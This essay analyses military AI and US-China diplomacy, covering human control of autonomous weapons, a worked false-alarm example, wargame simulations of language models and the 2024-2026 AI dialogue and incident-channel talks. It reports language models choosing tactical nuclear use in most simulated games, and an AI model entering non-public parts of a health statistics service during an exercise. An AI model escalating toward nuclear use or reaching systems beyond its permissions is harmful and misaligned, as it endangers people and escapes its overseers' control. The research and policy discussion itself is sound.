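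Jamming adds to the pressure for autonomy, because a weapon that cannot communicate with its operator must act alone or abort its mission. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan, because communications there may be impossible. It links this need to Replicator, a Pentagon program launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems.

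These arguments are strong for missile defense and drone combat but much weaker for the decisions that start wars. Assembling an invasion fleet takes weeks, and a government deciding how to respond does not have to match the speed of a missile.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen delays the action but adds little judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS (2026) points out that humans were in the loop both times, but automation had left them with a poor understanding of what the system was doing.

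### China's position on human control

Beijing has endorsed human control for years. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) says that relevant weapons "must be under human control" and that humans must be able to suspend them at any time. It holds humans ultimately responsible and warns against using technology before it is mature.

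In a working paper for UN talks the next year, China (2022) proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of target or circumstances, and learns to do things its makers did not expect. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control and people could suspend them.

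The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five features, so it would prohibit very little. Kania had criticized a nearly identical list from 2018, because no military appeared to want a weapon it could not switch off, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate killing. A drone that chooses and attacks targets by itself, which the Pentagon would call an autonomous weapon, could fall outside the ban if it had a working off switch.

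In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) again calls for human control and responsibility. In March 2026, defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the US military had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used it extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. He opposed letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

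His mention of war decisions is useful because it covers the software that advises commanders as well as weapons, but he did not explain how much influence is excessive. None of these documents specifies whether "human control" means approving each attack or merely being able to stop one, which weapons are "relevant", or whether humans must still be able to suspend a weapon when its radio link is jammed. They also give other countries no way to check compliance. The Pentagon's directive is vague in some of the same ways, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and leaves commanders to work out what is appropriate. But China had no known equivalent to that directive when Kania wrote.

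### An invented example: one false alarm a day

A hypothetical example shows why review time matters. A warning tool watches the Taiwan Strait and screens 1,000 ambiguous radar and sonar tracks a day. If it wrongly reports an attack for 0.1 percent of them, it produces about one false alarm a day.

At first, officers have 30 minutes to review each alarm. They can check a second radar, compare the track with civilian flight plans and send an aircraft to look. If these checks catch 999 of every 1,000 false alarms, one gets through to senior commanders about every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years.

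Then the other side deploys missiles that fly about a kilometer a second and can cross 180 kilometers of water in three minutes. That leaves the officers only that long to review an alarm, enough for a second look at the screen and perhaps one phone call. If they catch only nine of every ten false alarms, one gets through every ten days, a hundred times as often as before, even though the tool is the same.

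Faster review has an equally large effect on how much commanders should trust an alarm. If a real attack is 1 percent likely on any given day of a long crisis, and neither the tool nor the officers ever miss one, 10,000 such days would produce roughly 100 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. After the slow review, 100 real and 10 false alarms reach the commanders, so an alarm is real about 91 percent of the time. After the fast review, 100 real and 1,000 false alarms reach them, so an alarm is real only about 9 percent of the time. With a first-strike threshold of 60 percent, a commander who still trusted alarms as he did under the slow review would attack, even though the actual chance that the alarm was real would be far below his threshold.

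The numbers could be worse in a real crisis. More ships and aircraft would produce more ambiguous tracks, and a storm or a military exercise could set off several alarms at once, which would seem to confirm one another. If one side scrambled fighters in response to a false alarm, the other side's tool would detect real fighters approaching.

A false alarm does not have to lead to an attack. Commanders could disperse their ships, call the other side or wait, particularly if they know how often the tool is wrong. They could also protect their forces well enough to survive a first strike, so they keep the 30 minutes.

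### Reasons the danger may be smaller

Better surveillance can calm a crisis. If satellite images show that China's landing ships are still in port and its reserves have not mobilized, Taiwan and the United States have less reason to fear an attack that day. In the formula, such information lowers the estimated chance of an enemy attack. But the same sensors can also improve targeting, which lowers the threshold for attacking first. Tracking missile launchers minute by minute is more threatening than monitoring ports and barracks, which is mostly reassuring.

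Machines may also make fewer mistakes than frightened people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Software that challenged their report might have prevented the attack. But the crew would have had to know when to trust it over their own judgment, and CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* identifies gaps in research on such trust.

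Commanders may also distrust their systems. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Stokes thinks PLA commanders could be reluctant to rely on AI because it is opaque, and Kania notes that Party leaders dislike giving up control to individual people, let alone machines. But Stokes adds that those leaders might trust programmable machines more than they trust people. Distrust can also come too late, as in 2003, when the US military effectively took the Patriot offline only after it had shot down a second friendly aircraft.

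### What simulations add

No war has tested these arguments, so researchers have turned to simulated crises. In the main recent simulations, they study large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Payne had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers in 21 games over 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, announcing an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

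Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. The deadlines also differed from a short review time because they fixed when a losing side's defeat became final, which gives that side a reason to gamble even if it has plenty of time to think.

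Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran a simpler test with real countries. They wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and gave them to eight American and Chinese models as multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every version of each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use in under 2 percent. The combined rate was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 percent when it advised the United States.

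The two studies give very different impressions of how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because Payne counted every game in which a model used them at least once. If a player had a 2 percent chance of using them at each decision, and decisions were independent, it would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, the average length of Payne's. The rest of the gap probably comes from his scenarios, in which a hostile opponent keeps responding, and from differences between the models tested.

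The more useful finding for decision-support systems is that models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, switched in this way on 42 percent. The PLA has specified DeepSeek models in some purchase requests, though nothing suggests that it wants them for nuclear advice, and a military version with its own data and instructions could behave differently.

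Jensen and colleagues also used only English, and their results may not hold for a Chinese staff officer, who would presumably write in Chinese. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

These studies don't measure how Chinese or American leaders would decide. Payne's game had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. An earlier US-China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) included national security experts. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when details of the scenario changed, but the game had no nuclear options. To learn whether AI advice makes war more likely, researchers would need to give officers the same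 crisis with and without the software and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying this kind of human-machine interaction, but Western researchers are unlikely to be able to run such a test with serving PLA commanders.

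## The case for US-China talks and what they have produced

Two governments preparing to fight each other can still both want to avoid a war that neither chose. Suppose a software fault causes a Chinese drone boat to ram an American destroyer. Neither government gains if Washington mistakes the collision for an attack. A quick, believable explanation from Beijing would help both, and neither would have to give up a weapon or change its position on Taiwan to offer or accept it.

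Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler make the case for talks in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which came out shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing in May. They expect the two countries to remain fierce rivals and think talks could, at best, keep AI from setting off crises and help leaders stop a crisis from escalating into war. They also consider military AI the easiest AI issue to discuss, because the two governments want different things on trade, surveillance and AI's effects on society.

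Chinese officials describe the danger in similar terms. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. But the two countries' interests overlap only partly. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to Party rule, which is not an American concern. Talks can also help only with wars that both sides would regard as mistakes, because a government planning an attack wants its rival to be confused.

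### What the proposals would change

Stokes and Remler would begin with the two countries' existing promise that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. They want Trump and Xi to reaffirm it and then have experts work out what it requires in practice. They would also extend the talks to conventional weapons. Officers could discuss, for example, what each side should do if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or if one country's autonomous ship hits the other's. Agreement on norms might come later, perhaps starting from American principles for military AI that 54 other countries support, but none of these steps would ban a weapon.

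*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, proposes firmer limits. It presents an American view from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese view from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, both members of a long-running US-China expert dialogue. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications or its most important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

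Jiang proposes a longer list of safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two militaries cannot use the term for very different levels of autonomy. Finally, he proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, through which one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

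Both proposals, as AsiaOne describes them, would restrict what AI does without a human, but neither would stop a human from ordering a cyberattack on nuclear command. Such an attack might be just as destabilizing as one launched by AI, because it would create the same "use or lose" pressure. The victim also couldn't see whether a person had given the order. It would be easier to judge whether a country had kept a promise to leave nuclear command alone altogether, but each military would have to give up an option it may want in a war.

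### From glossaries to official talks

Sisson and Jiang's group is a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between experts from two countries intended to inform their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run it since October 2019. The participants also produced parallel glossaries explaining how the American and Chinese sides use terms related to AI and autonomy. Comparing definitions is slow, but it can expose a disagreement before officials sign a text that relies on the disputed terms. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the group has influenced either government.

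The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Stokes and Remler write that it took a year of difficult diplomacy to get that one sentence. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed.

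Official contact resumed in 2026. At their Beijing summit in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the topics they touched on lightly.

The first session took place in New York on September 20, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met for trade negotiations. The US side proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move from "opaque to more transparency". China's commerce ministry called the session the countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China,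 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was not their first AI dialogue overall, because the Geneva meeting came earlier.

Xi visited Washington later that week. On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. China confirmed both steps the next day but called the subject AI, according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China promised one in November.

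### Did the November round take place?

Both sides had ideas for the agenda. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. According to the account's post, which Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the specifics the governments needed to agree on included what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would make the channel more than voluntary.

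Bessent's list overlapped with this one. Before leaving for Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet again in November, he said the dialogue there would cover methods for testing AI models and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the meeting, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the AI round, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

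Trump and Xi met on November 19. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements.

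The Chinese account is vaguer. In the official summary, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer communication about AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The summary contains no pledge about military decisions and does not mention an AI dialogue round. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell whether Bessent described a real private understanding or turned Xi's general remark into something firmer.

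There is also no public sign that a separate round took place. On November 24 a Caixin caption still gave November as the date for the next dialogue, and by early December neither government had announced a meeting or any decisions from one. Washington may count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had spoken of a dialogue there. Either way, the governments have published no list of reportable incidents, no deadlines and no contact point. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

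### Can a promise help if nobody can check it?

The dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan accepts this and judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps, like hotlines and notifications, that reduce the risk of misreading a rival. The dialogue and the channel would not slow AI development in either country or change which one is ahead.

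Lonergan draws a comparison with the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled. In 1972 they agreed on rules for how their warships should signal and keep clear of each other, without limiting the size of either navy. Lonergan warns that AI brings new difficulties as well as opportunities. One difficulty is that a captain can see whether another ship is keeping its distance but not whether a human approved what its software did.

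A message that no one can verify can still be useful if a country is less likely to send it during an attack than after an accident. Suppose American commanders see a 70 percent chance that a drone boat's ramming was the start of an attack. In the earlier example, striking first looked better above 60 percent. China then reports an accident. If it would send that report after 90 percent of real accidents and also in 90 percent of real attacks, the estimate stays at 70 percent. But suppose China backs the report by ordering its other drones back to port, which it would do after 90 percent of real accidents but in only 30 percent of real attacks. The estimate then falls to about 44 percent, and waiting becomes the better choice.

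Silence has the opposite effect. With the same figures, commanders who expected a report but received none would raise their estimate from 70 to about 94 percent. So a channel that one side doesn't use can make a crisis worse than it would be with no channel.

China's record of not answering American calls is a serious problem for the hotline Jiang proposed. During the balloon incident of February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, blames a rigid hierarchy in which no one wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which she thinks could take "days if not longer". Jiang proposed the hotline partly for automated cyber exchanges that move too fast for people to intervene, and a reply that takes days would come far too late for those.

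Kelly and colleagues recommend building a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Practice would probably help most with routine matters, such as who calls whom and what a notice should contain. The governments could also approve a short standard message in advance, so an officer could report an accident without waiting for the leadership to settle its full position. Beijing would have to let fairly junior people send it. The purges of senior officers make this harder to imagine, since they give everyone below them good reason to wait for instructions.

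### What the two governments have not defined

The public texts do not define most of their important terms, including "incident." OpenAI has reported that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington might consider it an embarrassing technical fault, while Beijing might consider it espionage. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common idea of how to respond to one.

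Bessent's descriptions of the Shenzhen agreement differ in scope. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could cover each target a drone selects. He then said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The two governments would give up almost nothing by making this second promise, because no government is known to want software to start a war by itself. Once a president had ordered an operation, thousands of drones could choose their own targets without breaking that promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

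Since the May summit, both governments have used the strategists' term "strategic stability" to describe their relationship as a whole. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two official accounts and finds that the governments meant different things by it. The U.S. account emphasized deals rather than the doctrine that Beijing promoted. Chinese officials have since described the AI dialogue as an integral part of the relationship. This could protect the dialogue while relations are good, but it could also give Beijing a reason to suspend it in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan.

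Vague terms let governments start talking before they agree. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons did not define its terms, but it still gave later negotiators something to build on. However, ambiguity that is harmless in a summit statement could be dangerous in a crisis if one government believes the other has broken a promise that the other never thought it had made.

### Would talks slow only one side?

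American skeptics worry that the United States would keep an agreement and China would not. Stokes and Remler take this worry seriously, citing China's poor compliance with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement in which the two countries promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. They answer that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can press for responsible behavior without accepting new limits on American forces. Other critics expect diplomacy to lead to concessions, and Stokes and Remler reply that talks are also a way to deliver threats clearly.

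This answer works well for a notification channel but less well for Sisson's rule. If China failed to report its accidents, the United States would be no worse armed than before, although it might have grown too confident that silence meant nothing was wrong. Under Sisson's rule, a military that kept human approval for cyberattacks on nuclear command might respond more slowly than one that secretly dropped it, and the difference could be hard to detect. This disadvantage is probably small for a government that would insist on human approval anyway, as both governments say they would for nuclear weapons.

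Former American officials also believe, Chow reports, that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns about the United States in the same way, so the benefit depends on which side asks better questions and reveals less.

Beijing has a similar fear, and argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but Chinese officials may find it harder to separate the two issues after the new limits.

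### Does any channel reach the PLA?

Bessent and He are economic officials. Their dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, and the incidents they have discussed mostly involve AI models that behave dangerously or escape control. The channel might not cover a naval collision in the Taiwan Strait, and even if it did, a message to the Treasury or China's commerce ministry would have to reach the commanders on the scene. The governments have not said who will staff the channel, and no public announcement gives the PLA or the Commission a role.

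Xi chairs the CMC, so he could in principle turn any promise he makes into an order to the whole PLA. There is no public evidence that the promises of 2024 or 2026 have led to such an order. China's foreign ministry is another possible route, since its arms control department handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, but it does not command troops.

A more direct connection may come from the two governments' agreement at the September summit to speed up their work on military crisis communications, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The militaries already have a crisis line, though Freeman doubts its usefulness. Extending it to cover AI accidents would come close to Jiang's proposal, which neither government had publicly endorsed by mid-September.

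The Commission would be a poor place to send an urgent warning, because it promotes new technology and does not command forces. Its officers would be more useful in the working-level talks that Stokes and Remler want, where specialists could compare how they test weapons or discuss what a machine should do when it loses its radio link. Including them would be difficult while outsiders cannot name the Commission's director. The case for a crisis channel does not depend on including them, because the channel is meant to reach the people who control the ships, aircraft and missiles.

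### The multilateral routes

China says it prefers the UN as the main forum for AI rules but is willing to talk to the United States directly. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that its foreign ministry repeated this three days after the September summit. Neither country has been eager to accept commitments in larger groups. Both declined to endorse the declaration on military AI from a 2026 international summit in A Coruña, Spain.

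In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The rules could cover weapons that the bilateral talks have barely addressed, but they would probably leave out the decision-support software that commanders use in a crisis.
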